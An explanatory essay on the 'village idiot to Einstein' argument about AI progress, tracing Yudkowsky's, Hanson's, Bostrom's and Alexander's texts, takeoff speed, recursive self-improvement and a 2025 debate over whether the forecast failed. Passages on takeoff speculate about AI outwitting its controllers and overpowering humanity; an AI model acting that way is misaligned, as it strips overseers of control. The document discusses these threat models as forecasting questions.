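# Have AI systems reached the general capability that the "village idiot to Einstein" argument is about?

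## The intelligence scale and why its meaning is disputed

The "village idiot to Einstein" argument compares how much human minds differ from one another with how much they differ from animal minds and from minds that engineers might one day build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the argument in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. He drew a line, the intelligence scale (also called the intelligence ladder), and marked on it a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein, with the two humans almost touching. Many readers took the picture as a forecast that AI would need a long time to reach the village idiot's level and would then pass Einstein almost at once.

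Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since spent years between those two marks on many tasks. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance. Some of his readers think he had little to concede, because they read the forecast as being about a general problem-solving ability that these programs have lacked.

### The two lines

Yudkowsky's essay has two main diagrams. One shows the scale as people meet it in everyday life, a line with only the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. Yudkowsky called this view parochial because people deal socially only with other people, so the human range looks to them like the whole range. His own line begins with the mouse and the chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein next to each other a little further along, and then continues far to the right. He filled that empty stretch with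 examples from science fiction, such as the "Jupiter Brain", a planet-sized computer.

He also drew a rival line, which he attributed to some academics, that evenly spaced the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot, the average human, the college professor and Einstein. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had told him something similar in 2006, on seeing the diagram: "I think Einstein should be way off on the right."

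None of these lines has a unit or a label, which has caused much of the later dispute. In the text, Yudkowsky described the distance as one between brain designs. He argued that Einstein's brain and the village idiot's have the same parts in the same places, apart from minor genetic differences, and that a chimpanzee's brain is much further from either. This design distance, meaning how differently two minds are built, need not match how differently they perform. *The range of human intelligence*, a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, gives the example of runners. Their bodies have nearly the same design, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

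According to the village-idiot-to-Einstein claim, the least and most able humans lie very close together on the intelligence scale. To forecast AI progress from this, one must also assume that a short distance on the scale takes engineers little work, and so little calendar time. AI Impacts separates this assumption from the chart itself. The crossing time is the calendar time AI takes to go from the bottom of the human range to the top.

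Scott Alexander put dates on the idea in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). Someone with the evenly spaced line in mind might expect AI to match a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's line, Alexander wrote, AI could match the mouse and the chimpanzee on the same dates, reach the average person on 1 January 2040 and reach Einstein on 2 January. (The dates were an illustration. Alexander went on to doubt the picture.)

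### Why the crossing time matters

Suppose AI becomes useful near the bottom of the human range, where it can answer letters or write simple programs, and dangerous near the top or above it, where it could outwit the people who are supposed to control it. The crossing time is then roughly how long people have to use AI, see it fail in small ways and fix the problems. Ten years would allow for many generations of systems, each designed using what people learned from earlier failures. If the crossing takes a day, the useful system and the dangerous one are practically the same, and existing safety methods have to work the first time.

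Takeoff, a related idea, is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The Alignment Forum's *AI Takeoff*, a glossary entry for AI safety researchers, distinguishes a soft takeoff, which lasts years or decades, from a hard one, which lasts minutes, days or months. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra argues that most disagreement about the danger of AI stems from disagreement about how fast takeoff will be. If it is fast enough, a country with a six-month lead in AI could end up centuries ahead in weapons technology. Even what Cotra calls a slow takeoff would lead from automated science to an unrecognisable world within years. She suspects that most sceptics about the danger expect no takeoff at all, and think that AI which automates science may speed research up modestly or only keep it going at its old pace.

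A short crossing time makes a fast takeoff more plausible, but either could happen without the other. AI might take decades to get from the village idiot to Einstein, then become able to do AI research by itself and far surpass Einstein within months. So evidence of a slow crossing is weaker evidence about what happens afterwards.

### Language models and their uneven abilities

The AI systems in this dispute are mostly language models, which are programs that predict what comes next in a text, one word or part of a word at a time. Developers train a large network of adjustable numbers on an enormous quantity of text, using an algorithm that adjusts the numbers when a prediction is wrong. Because people wrote nearly all of that text, this is a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce what humans have written or done.

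More recently, developers have added a different kind of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that the model attempts a problem and the developers' software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Developers also train the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A language model trained in this way to work through problems at length is called a reasoning model.

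The experts illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training immediately answered "sugar cube" and then made up reasons why that fitted. A reasoning model wrote out several candidates, including a pencil and a candle, compared each with the clues and settled on a coffee bean.

Training a model to imitate people draws it towards their level, while rewarding it for correct answers doesn't tie it to any human level.

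Neither kind produces abilities in the order people acquire them. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a small demonstration. Bhatia trained the type of network that underlies ChatGPT only on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. A conventional algorithm supplied the solutions. The trained model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards, and on 2,996 of 3,000 test boards it played exactly the algorithm's moves.

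Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from solved. It made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that could not move, and lost. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%. Random scrambling almost never produces an easy board (about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution), so the model had almost no easy boards to imitate. A child learning the puzzle would solve easy boards before hard ones.

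Large models show the same pattern to a greater degree. They are far above most people at some tasks and below them at others, which researchers often call jaggedness. Two events from the same week of November 2026 show how wide the gap between their strongest and weakest abilities has become.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's language model Claude, as Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct.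 In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites an account of months of repeated work in which an expert guided the model.

Four days after Alpöge's release, a team at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test made of questions that most people find easy. One question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and models from several companies got it wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of all the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and over close variants of the same question. Of the wrong answers, 73% were failures to see what was in an image.

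The figures exaggerate how often a model fails on simple everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. They do show that the strongest systems of late 2026 fail on some of these questions. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't reliably count mugs is hard to place on a single line.

### A forecast with a condition in it

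Read as a forecast, the village-idiot-to-Einstein claim is that once AI has ability X, it will soon pass the best humans. The forecast applies only to AI systems that already have X. Similarly, if a cook says the pasta will be ready ten minutes after the water boils, an hour's wait proves the cook wrong only if the water has been boiling.

Judging the claim that AI would move quickly from village idiot to Einstein requires knowing whether AI has reached the general capability the argument is about, and when. If AI reached it in 2023, each later year in which the best humans stayed ahead counts against the claim. If AI has still not reached it, or reached it last month, those years are not evidence either way. Yudkowsky's chart labels a point "village idiot" without defining this capability, and people have defined it in at least three ways.

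The scale can be read as measuring **skill at many separate tasks**. On this reading, AI enters the human range at a task when it matches weak human performers and leaves the range when it beats the best. This is the easiest version to measure. AI Impacts found that chess programs needed roughly forty years to rise from a weak player's rating to the world champion's, and that Go programs needed about 25 years to cover most of the human range. But excelling at chess alone does not put a program near Einstein on the scale. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the usual reason, which is that people place such programs below humans, however well they play, because the programs can do only one or a few things and a human can do very many. Language models weaken that objection, since a single model can attempt thousands of different tasks.

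**Broad competence at human level.** Here X is a single system that does about as well as an ordinary person across all kinds of mental work. It is hard to say what "about as well" means for a system with uneven abilities. Alexander discussed this problem in 2017 using self-driving cars, which had faster reflexes than any driver and never got lost, but coped badly with ice or with animals on the road. He suggested that such a machine may never have been at human level in anything, and that its strengths and weaknesses averaged out to a score inside the human range. Judged by the average, language models met this condition some time ago. The coffee mugs would matter to a stricter judge, who might require competence at everything an ordinary person can do.

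**Autonomous research ability.** The most demanding version requires a system that can settle an open question without human direction. This is part of what defenders of the claim usually mean by general capability, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems in many fields, including through original research, without human direction. Any verdict on this condition goes out of date quickly. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written in August, days after OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) said that language models still did not seem better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, their speed would have led to many more results. In October OpenAI released 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to the account that Torres cites.

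The choice of condition X affects both whether the claim has failed and how informative it is. If X is very weak, the claim was false before anyone had heard of language models, because chess programs were beating weak human players decades ago. A very strong X makes the claim almost uninformative. Most people cannot do original research, so an AI that can do it unaided has already covered much of the distance to Einstein, and nobody would be surprised if it covered the rest quickly.

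Forecasters also define the start of takeoff differently. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the subject widely known, measured it from human-level AI. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. Cotra points out that people who use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a fairly mild level of ability will, for that reason alone, appear to expect a longer takeoff.

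It also matters when somebody chose X. If general capability was part of the claim in 2008, defenders who bring it up now are reading the claim correctly. If they added it after language models had arrived and failed to quickly surpass Einstein, they moved the goalposts, which means adding or tightening a condition after the evidence has come in to save a claim.

Critics hold that AI reached the village idiot's level years ago and that its slow progress since then has refuted the claim. They say defenders added the requirement of general capability later. Defenders hold that the claim was always about general capability, which language models have lacked, so the years these models have spent in the human range on particular tasks do not test the claim.

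## What the original texts say

Yudkowsky and others wrote about the intelligence scale long before ChatGPT, so their texts can help settle whether general capability was part of the claim from the start. The texts contain four claims that are easy to confuse:

- Human minds, from the village idiot's to Einstein's, differ very little in design (the small gap).
- Minds far more capable than Einstein's are possible (the room above).
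- AI will get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's quickly (the short crossing).
- The scale ranks minds by a general ability and not by their skill at particular tasks (the general scale).

Of these claims, slow progress by language models could refute only the forecast that AI will move quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. The defenders' reply depends on the claim that the scale measures general capability.

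### What the chart ranks

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argued that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein "is tiny, in the space of brain designs", and that there is room for minds above Einstein's. He admitted that his science-fiction examples of greater minds were weak evidence for the second claim, but he also listed faults in the human brain. It evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and it has to work at full power to multiply two three-digit numbers. He compared doing physics with such a brain to building the fastest car ever made out of Jello.

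Yudkowsky gave no dates and wrote nothing about how fast engineers would move along the line. The essay belongs to a series on how much a mind can infer from little evidence. The next post, *Einstein's Superpowers*, criticizes the habit of treating great scientists as if they had magical gifts. However, Yudkowsky opened the essay by saying that he drew the chart when he lectured on "the Singularity". The later book version changes the term to "the intelligence explosion", meaning a runaway process in which AI builds better AI. His audiences saw the chart during a talk about very fast progress, so they could understandably have taken it as a forecast.

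The line has no label, but everything Yudkowsky put on it is a whole mind. Near the right-hand end he placed Deep Thought, the all-knowing computer in Douglas Adams's novels, and added that he didn't mean the chess computer of the same name. The clarification was a joke, but it fits a scale on which brilliance at chess alone wouldn't put a machine near the top.

In the comments, a reader, Anna Salamon, pointed out that one could draw two scales, one for how much design work it takes to build a mind and one for how much that mind can achieve, for example in solving problems or inventing technology. She thought the step from chimpanzee to human was obviously far bigger than any step between humans on the scale of design work, but she was less sure about the scale of achievement. Yudkowsky called this a "fair point". He doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his critics supposed,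 but agreed that his picture was less obvious for achievement.

Yudkowsky also explained why he didn't want to rank minds by their accomplishments. If one clone of Einstein spends his life in an asylum and another with the same education gets to do physics, the second will look much more intelligent. Yudkowsky wanted the chart to be about "the generator that spins to produce accomplishments". Another reader defended a single scale by arguing that real intelligence has to carry over from one kind of environment to many others, so at least one person in 2008 was reading the chart as a scale of general ability.

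Yudkowsky's posts from the end of that year are more explicit. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains them, along with replies by the economist Robin Hanson and the transcript of a 2011 live debate between the two. Yudkowsky described thinking as optimisation, a search for good solutions to "whatever your problem is". On this account, a mind is efficient if it uses its computing power and information well in that search. He wrote that intelligence is "about being able to learn lots of things", rather than knowing lots of things. His example of mere knowledge was Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by typing in facts as formal statements. He wrote that he wouldn't fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. In another post he compared programs of this kind to "a tape recorder playing back human words".

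We can't simply apply Yudkowsky's verdict on Cyc to language models, because they learn from examples and nobody types in their knowledge. But by December 2008 he had written that he meant a general ability to learn, and that a large stock of knowledge was no substitute for it, so defenders of the argument did not invent this distinction after ChatGPT.

Yudkowsky argued that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is small, on the grounds that all human brains have the same parts. This argument is weaker than it looks. One commenter replied that mice have those parts too, so by the same reasoning the gap between a mouse and Einstein is also tiny.

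In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky offered a better argument. Suppose a complex piece of brain machinery needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one. Only about one person in a thousand (0.5 to the tenth power) would have all ten, so the machinery would almost never work. Evolution can therefore build complex machinery only from genes that nearly everyone already has. He concluded that people share all their complex parts and differ in small adjustments.

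This is a good reason to think that human brains are alike. But Yudkowsky went on to say that chimpanzees have "almost exactly the same brain areas as us", some of them smaller. If so, a list of parts can't explain why the chart puts the chimpanzee so far to the left. The chimpanzee differs from us mainly in what it can't do. That is a difference on Salamon's scale of achievement, where Yudkowsky had conceded that the small gap was less obvious.

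### The crossing that takes a month

Yudkowsky gave a duration for AI's progress from the village idiot's level to Einstein's in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter he was writing in 2007 for Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He wrote that AI might make an "apparently sharp jump in intelligence" purely because people misjudge the scale. They treat the village idiot and Einstein as its two ends, when these are "nearly indistinguishable points on the scale of minds-in-general".

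He then pictured an arrow that marks the level of AI and moves steadily upwards. It passes the mouse and the chimpanzee while people still call AI dumb because it "cannot speak fluent language or write science papers". Then, within about a month, the arrow goes "from infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein". The arrow never speeds up, but AI seems to jump because people start paying attention only when it reaches the few levels they can tell apart.

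This is the nearest Yudkowsky came to the forecast that readers found in the chart, and in the next sentence he wrote, "I do not think this exact scenario is plausible", mainly because he didn't expect a self-improving AI to move at "a linear creep". He was objecting to the arrow's steady speed, so the disclaimer doesn't suggest that he expected a slow crossing. But it does mean that his own expectation of a fast crossing wasn't based on the small gap.

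The chapter also contains the critics' best evidence. In the imagined scenario, AI can neither use language fluently nor write science papers until it reaches the human range, and then it gains both abilities within about a month. Real language models wrote fluently for years before they produced important research. A defender can answer that Yudkowsky was describing what unimpressed onlookers would notice, in a scenario he rejected. But he still chose fluent language as a sign that an AI has reached at least the village idiot's level, and he didn't warn that a machine might acquire it without the general ability behind it.

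He thought it probable that AI would make very large jumps, but was unwilling to offer narrow confidence intervals. He also gave two reasons for assuming such jumps might happen that were not forecasts. The assumption was cautious, and it discouraged people from building AI they didn't understand. He wrote that in a field where caution meant assuming slow progress, he would demand plans that still worked if AI "lingers at a near-human stage for years or longer".

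### From a short distance to a short time

A small gap between the village idiot and Einstein does not imply that AI will cross it quickly. Suppose we could measure design distance, with the chimpanzee at 0, the village idiot at 100 and Einstein at 101. If developers had improved AI by 5 units a year, they would have taken twenty years to get from the chimpanzee to the village idiot. The time they need for the last unit depends on their speed from then on.

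| Distance from village idiot to Einstein | Speed after the village idiot | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | still 5 units a year | about 10 weeks |
| 1 unit | 0.1 units a year | 10 years |
| 100 units | 5 units a year at first, doubling every month | about 8 months |

With the same tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein, the AI takes ten weeks to cross it if the work stays as easy as before, and ten years if the work becomes fifty times harder. In the last row the gap isn't small, because Einstein is as far above the village idiot as the village idiot is above the chimpanzee. The AI still crosses it quickly because it has begun to speed up its own improvement.

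The small gap implies a short crossing only if progress covers design distance at a roughly steady speed. Without that premise, the short crossing has to be argued separately from self-improvement, and that argument works whether the gap is small or large. In the chapter, Yudkowsky used a steady speed to illustrate the month-long crossing and immediately said that he didn't believe progress would be steady.

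He comes closest to defending the premise when he discusses evolution in the debate with Hanson. He argued that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on brains, and that brains improved at a steady or slightly increasing rate. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and human intelligence did not require a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and its prefrontal cortex six times. He concluded that the search for better brains had not run into diminishing returns, at least up to the human level.

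That last qualification matters because the disputed abilities lie within the human range. Evolution never had to advance from the village idiot to Einstein, because both occur in the same population. The abilities that are easy to engineer also differ from those that were easy to evolve. Computers could multiply three-digit numbers, Yudkowsky's example of a task that strains the human brain, decades before they could do many things a chimpanzee does easily.

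Hanson saw the gap in the reasoning at the time. He accepted that evolution's designs are clumsy and that better minds are therefore possible, but said he could not infer from this how easy it would be to find the improvements quickly. When Yudkowsky answered that correcting the brain's visible flaws would be enough to get past the human level, Hanson said that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

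Hanson also doubted that design was the right thing to measure. He thought a mind is powerful mostly because it contains many useful things, such as facts, routines and strategies, much as New York is powerful because of everything in it. A new city on an empty desert site wouldn't attract many New Yorkers, even with a better street plan. If he is right, two minds with almost the same design can differ greatly in what they contain, and turning one into the other would require supplying the difference piece by piece.

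### Self-improvement and its threshold

Yudkowsky's main argument for speed was that an AI that becomes good at programming AI can improve itself, which makes it even better at doing so. The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed this in 1965. Yudkowsky explained why the change could be sudden by comparing it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942.

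In a nuclear reactor, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. Whether the reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is 0.9994, the reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. The physicists had added uranium slowly and steadily, but the reactor's behaviour changed completely as *k* passed 1. Yudkowsky expected a similar change in an AI when each improvement it made to itself led, on average, to more than one further improvement.

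In the debate he gave a second comparison, a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, reaching $30 after three years, but if the owner buys more bonds with it, the total compounds. With *y* as the total so far and *m* as the rate of return, the first case is *y = m·t* and the second is *dy/dt = m·y*, whose solution is the exponential *y = e^(m·t)*. Yudkowsky used these equations to show why trends from a world without the feedback loop may not continue in a world with it, though he didn't think equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI. He expected that once the loop closed, progress would either fizzle out or explode, since only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would produce something in between.

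Neither comparison refers to the village idiot or Einstein, nor does the forecast Yudkowsky based on them. On 1 December 2008 he wrote that AI would probably make a fast leap at some point in its development, with "fast" meaning "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". By the end of the leap, the AI would be able to quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. He said he didn't mean "a little Einstein". Ten days later he loosened the timing, writing that a leap that took two years would "still carry the weight of the argument".

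Yudkowsky also called a newly built AI "a baby" that would stop improving almost at once if it had to improve itself. People would first have to improve it through ordinary research, until it could make improvements large enough to lead to others. When Hanson said Yudkowsky expected an AI to rise from insignificance to world domination in about a week, Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he expected "some number of years to push the AI up to a critical point" before the leap.

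Yudkowsky placed this critical point on the chart at, or "probably considerably before", a mind slightly above the human level that could write its own textbooks on AI. This sets only an upper limit, though his wording favours an earlier point over a later one. If the critical point lies below the village idiot, the whole human range falls within the leap and AI crosses it in weeks. If it lies close to Einstein, people have to bring AI through most of the human range by ordinary research, which could take a decade or more without contradicting anything he wrote in the debate.

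Five years on, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the matter as an open question. He asked how much further improvement an AI gets back when it invests its abilities in improving itself, and described three possible worlds:

- If returns shrink quickly, self-improvement fizzles. He illustrated this with returns that grow only as the logarithm of the effort. An effort of 1,000 units then yields about 6.91 units of improvement, and adding those to the effort raises the yield by less than 0.01.
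- If returns stay about where they have been in the world economy, growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- If returns are high, an AI can rewrite its software or acquire more computers and quickly leave humans behind.

Yudkowsky favoured the last of the three scenarios, mainly because people could never use the profits of science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. But he also wrote that nobody understood well how hard it is to improve a general AI, and that one shouldn't expect calculations as exact as Fermi's. None of the three scenarios depends on the gap between the village idiot and Einstein being small.

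### Bostrom's version

In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Brundage reports that Bostrom followed Yudkowsky in suggesting that the village idiot probably differs less from Einstein than Einstein does from a superintelligence. Bostrom was clear that he meant general ability. In an interview with Fitch, *Letter from Utopia*, he is quoted as defining a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest".

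Bostrom drew his own version of the scale and, under it, added a forecast that Yudkowsky's essay lacks. He wrote that building a machine with the general smartness of a village idiot would almost certainly be harder and take longer than improving that machine until it was much smarter than any human. Of the passages that mention the village idiot, this one comes closest to the claim in dispute, because its forecast starts from a machine with a village idiot's general smartness.

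Bostrom's claim is far weaker than a prediction that AI would go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's in a month. He only wrote that this step would take less time than reaching the village idiot's level. Researchers have worked on AI since the 1950s, so if they had reached that level in 2023, after almost seventy years, taking another thirty years to reach Einstein's would still have confirmed his claim.

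Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom compared AI to a train that might not stop, or even slow down, at "Humanville Station". His reasons were the advantages of digital minds, such as the ease of copying them and adding memory, and a simple formula. The speed at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). In the opening chapter, *Past developments and present capabilities*, he also mentioned that each phase of economic growth has been much faster than the one before, but he said he placed little weight on this pattern.

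The premise missing from the essay can be stated using the formula. If effort and difficulty both stay constant from the village idiot to Einstein, AI covers that distance at a steady speed. If difficulty rises fiftyfold, covering it takes fifty times as long unless effort rises too. Bostrom expected effort to rise sharply at the crossover, his term for the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers do.

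Brundage collects objections to both halves of the formula. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress much faster. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, thought that exponentially growing complexity might limit AI as it limits human minds. Computers could then end up about as smart as people, with faster access to much more knowledge. Bostrom himself wrote that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded".

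### The popular versions

Many people learned of the argument from popular accounts by other writers, which are bolder than Yudkowsky's own texts. Tim Urban's 2015 article on AI for his blog *Wait But Why* draws on Bostrom. In it, people watch AI reach the village idiot's level, find this endearing, and are surprised when it passes Einstein just afterwards. Urban also describes a scenario in which developers take decades to build a machine that understands the world as well as a four-year-old. Within an hour the machine has unified the theories of physics, and ninety minutes later it is 170,000 times as intelligent as a human. The article merges the small gap between the village idiot and Einstein with self-improvement, and a reader could easily think that the small gap leads to self-improvement.

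Scott Alexander imagined an AI that is at the level of a cow and proves the Riemann hypothesis a month later. On that timetable, AI would be roughly human-level for hardly any time. By the time Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, people had been using language models for years.

Alexander's most careful treatment is *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), which uses numbers to show the missing premise. He invents two intelligence scales, warning that real IQ doesn't work this way, and supposes that AI gains two points a year on both.

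| | Village idiot | Average human | Einstein | Years from village idiot to Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread scale | 60 points (year 2050) | 100 (2070) | 200 (2120) | 70 |
| Compressed scale | 90 points (year 2050) | 98 (2054) | 100 (2055) | 5 |

He held the speed fixed, so the difference between seventy years and five comes entirely from where he put the marks. He defended the compressed scale by citing evolutionary time. Rat-like animals took about fifty million years to evolve into chimpanzees, and humans took five million more, but getting from an average human to Einstein took no evolution at all. His scale fits this evidence only loosely. It makes the step from chimpanzee to village idiot thirty points, the same as the step from rat to chimpanzee, when by evolutionary time it should be about three.

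Alexander's evidence that AI would cross the range of human ability quickly also came from a single skill, Go. In 1997 the best Go program could beat an eleven-year-old only with a large handicap in its favour, and in March 2016 a program beat the champion Lee Sedol. He described this as eighteen years from "dumber than children" to the top, and said the last stretch, from never having won a professional game to beating the champion, took six months. Yet in the same document he wrote that AI still had nothing like humans' flexible intelligence across domains. If Go counts as evidence for a quick crossing, it is hard to deny that slow progress at other single tasks counts as evidence against it.

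He treated self-improvement separately, as the reason to fear even faster progress. In his example, an AI begins the year with a breakthrough every nine days, and each breakthrough shortens the wait for the next by about a tenth. The waits never total more than about ninety days, so by the end of March breakthroughs are arriving every second. The distance from the village idiot to Einstein makes no difference to the result in this example either.

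### Which texts make which claims

| Text | Small gap | Room above | Short crossing | General scale | Starting condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) | Yes | Yes | No | Implies it; clearer in the comments | None |
| Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) | Yes | Yes | Describes a month, then doubts that exact scenario | Implies it | None for the month; a threshold for self-improvement |
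| Yudkowsky's side in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2008 and 2011) | Yes, in 2011 | Yes | Weeks or hours, perhaps two years, counted from the threshold | Yes | AI can keep improving itself |
| *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) | Plays no part in the scenarios | Yes | Only if returns on self-improvement are high | Yes | AI gets lasting returns from improving itself |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Yes | Yes | Shorter than the time taken to reach the village idiot | Yes | A village idiot's general smartness |
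| Urban (2015) | Yes | Yes | Hours | Yes | A four-year-old's general understanding |
| *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) | Yes | Yes | Five years or about one, depending on the example; days or weeks in a fast takeoff | Yes, though the evidence is Go | None beyond a place on the invented scale |

The texts give two kinds of starting condition. Bostrom and Urban start the crossing at a low level of general ability, that of a four-year-old or a village idiot. Yudkowsky starts the leap when an AI can keep improving itself, which requires the ability to do AI research. He stated this condition in 2008, so it wasn't added in response to language models.

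But the ability to do original research is a condition for the leap, and none of these passages makes it a condition for reaching the village idiot's mark. It would be a strange condition, since a person at that mark doesn't do research either. A defender who says that AI enters the human range only when it can do original research is applying a threshold from the argument about self-improvement to the bottom of the chart. The texts better support the claim that AI must first match an ordinary person's general ability to learn and to cope with unfamiliar problems.

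## What Yudkowsky and his readers later said the claim meant

The 2008 essay gives no duration, so readers who took the chart as a forecast had to supply their own. In 2025 Yudkowsky told them they had understood him correctly and that he had been wrong.

### The exchange of 2025

The discussion began on the social network X, where a user called the chart "completely wrong" and said this was the biggest lesson of the last few years. Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance", partly out of youthful idealism, but wrote that this was one of the few subjects on which his peers had clearly bet against him, and that he had won. He added that the stretch in question was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

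Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discussed the post on an online forum. He had long considered the claim the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his circle being badly wrong about AI. He thought they had never publicly reckoned with the error, even though it had been getting clearer for eight years. He wanted to know why Yudkowsky had got it wrong, and how much time Yudkowsky now expected between one level of intelligence and the next.

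Adam Scholl, another member of the forum, found both posts confusing. He had read the essay as saying that people can infer little about how large differences in intelligence can get from the differences they have experienced. Nothing language models have done is evidence for or against that. Shlegeris immediately conceded that his own reading had been sloppy, said he agreed with the essay, and wondered whether Yudkowsky had misread his own essay in the same way.

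Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had nothing to take back. Yudkowsky said the mistake he had admitted was about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". He hadn't thought either of them was talking about how much room there is above Einstein.

Yudkowsky's admission is good evidence of what he had expected, since people rarely admit to failed predictions they never made. Scholl's summary of the essay is still accurate, but a defender who says there was never a prediction about time now has to contradict Yudkowsky, who drew the chart. The admission is weaker evidence of why he expected it. In 2008 he expected fast progress because he thought AI would improve itself, so he could have been wrong about the timing and still right that human minds differ little in design.

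Yudkowsky conceded only that systems which look like a village idiot took years to start looking like Einstein. Because he said "apparently", his concession is compatible with the early systems having lacked a village idiot's general ability. One reader objected even to this weaker description, arguing that the danger depends on whether a system has whatever it is in people that lets them change the world, and that passing more tests each year doesn't establish that.

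Shlegeris's complaint about silence was a little unfair, because Yudkowsky had already said in a 2023 interview that GPT-4 was "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had pictured. He explained that he had thought too little about AIs with only some human abilities because an AI with all of them is much easier to imagine.

Another participant took the chart to imply that the computers, energy and code behind the best models of 2025 would already be enough to build a superintelligence, if people knew how. This reading concerns neither time nor the room above human intelligence. It can be tested one day, and there is a little evidence for it, since engineers learned within a few years to train a model as good as GPT-4 with far fewer resources than the original. The same participant compared Meta's Llama 4 to the village idiot and OpenAI's GPT-5 to Einstein, because the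 two models have broadly the same design and differ in details. The comparison supports the idea that the village idiot and Einstein are close in design, though the two models perform very differently.

### How short was short?

Some readers thought the chart could still prove right. One pointed out that until December 2024 the best available models barely reasoned, and that eight months later two systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This reader suggested that if AI matched Einstein within another couple of years, the time it took to get there from the village idiot's level would count as very short. Another would have called the curve nearly vertical even if reaching Einstein's level took ten more years and two major theoretical breakthroughs.

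A participant who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, remembered the claim differently. This person agreed that ten years is short on a cosmic scale, but said that at MIRI they had understood Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from being almost useless for intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The participant added that many other forecasts from people around MIRI made sense only on that assumption, and wished that everybody had been clearer at the time about what they were predicting.

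This is one person's memory of how they interpreted somebody else, but it fits the "weeks or hours" that Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008. It also covers a wider range of capability than the chart does. An AI that is almost useless for intellectual work is below the village idiot, and one that can overpower humanity is above Einstein, so the human range would take up only part of those days or months. Anyone who now calls five or ten years "short" is using a much looser standard for the duration, though not for the starting condition, than people at MIRI apparently had in mind.

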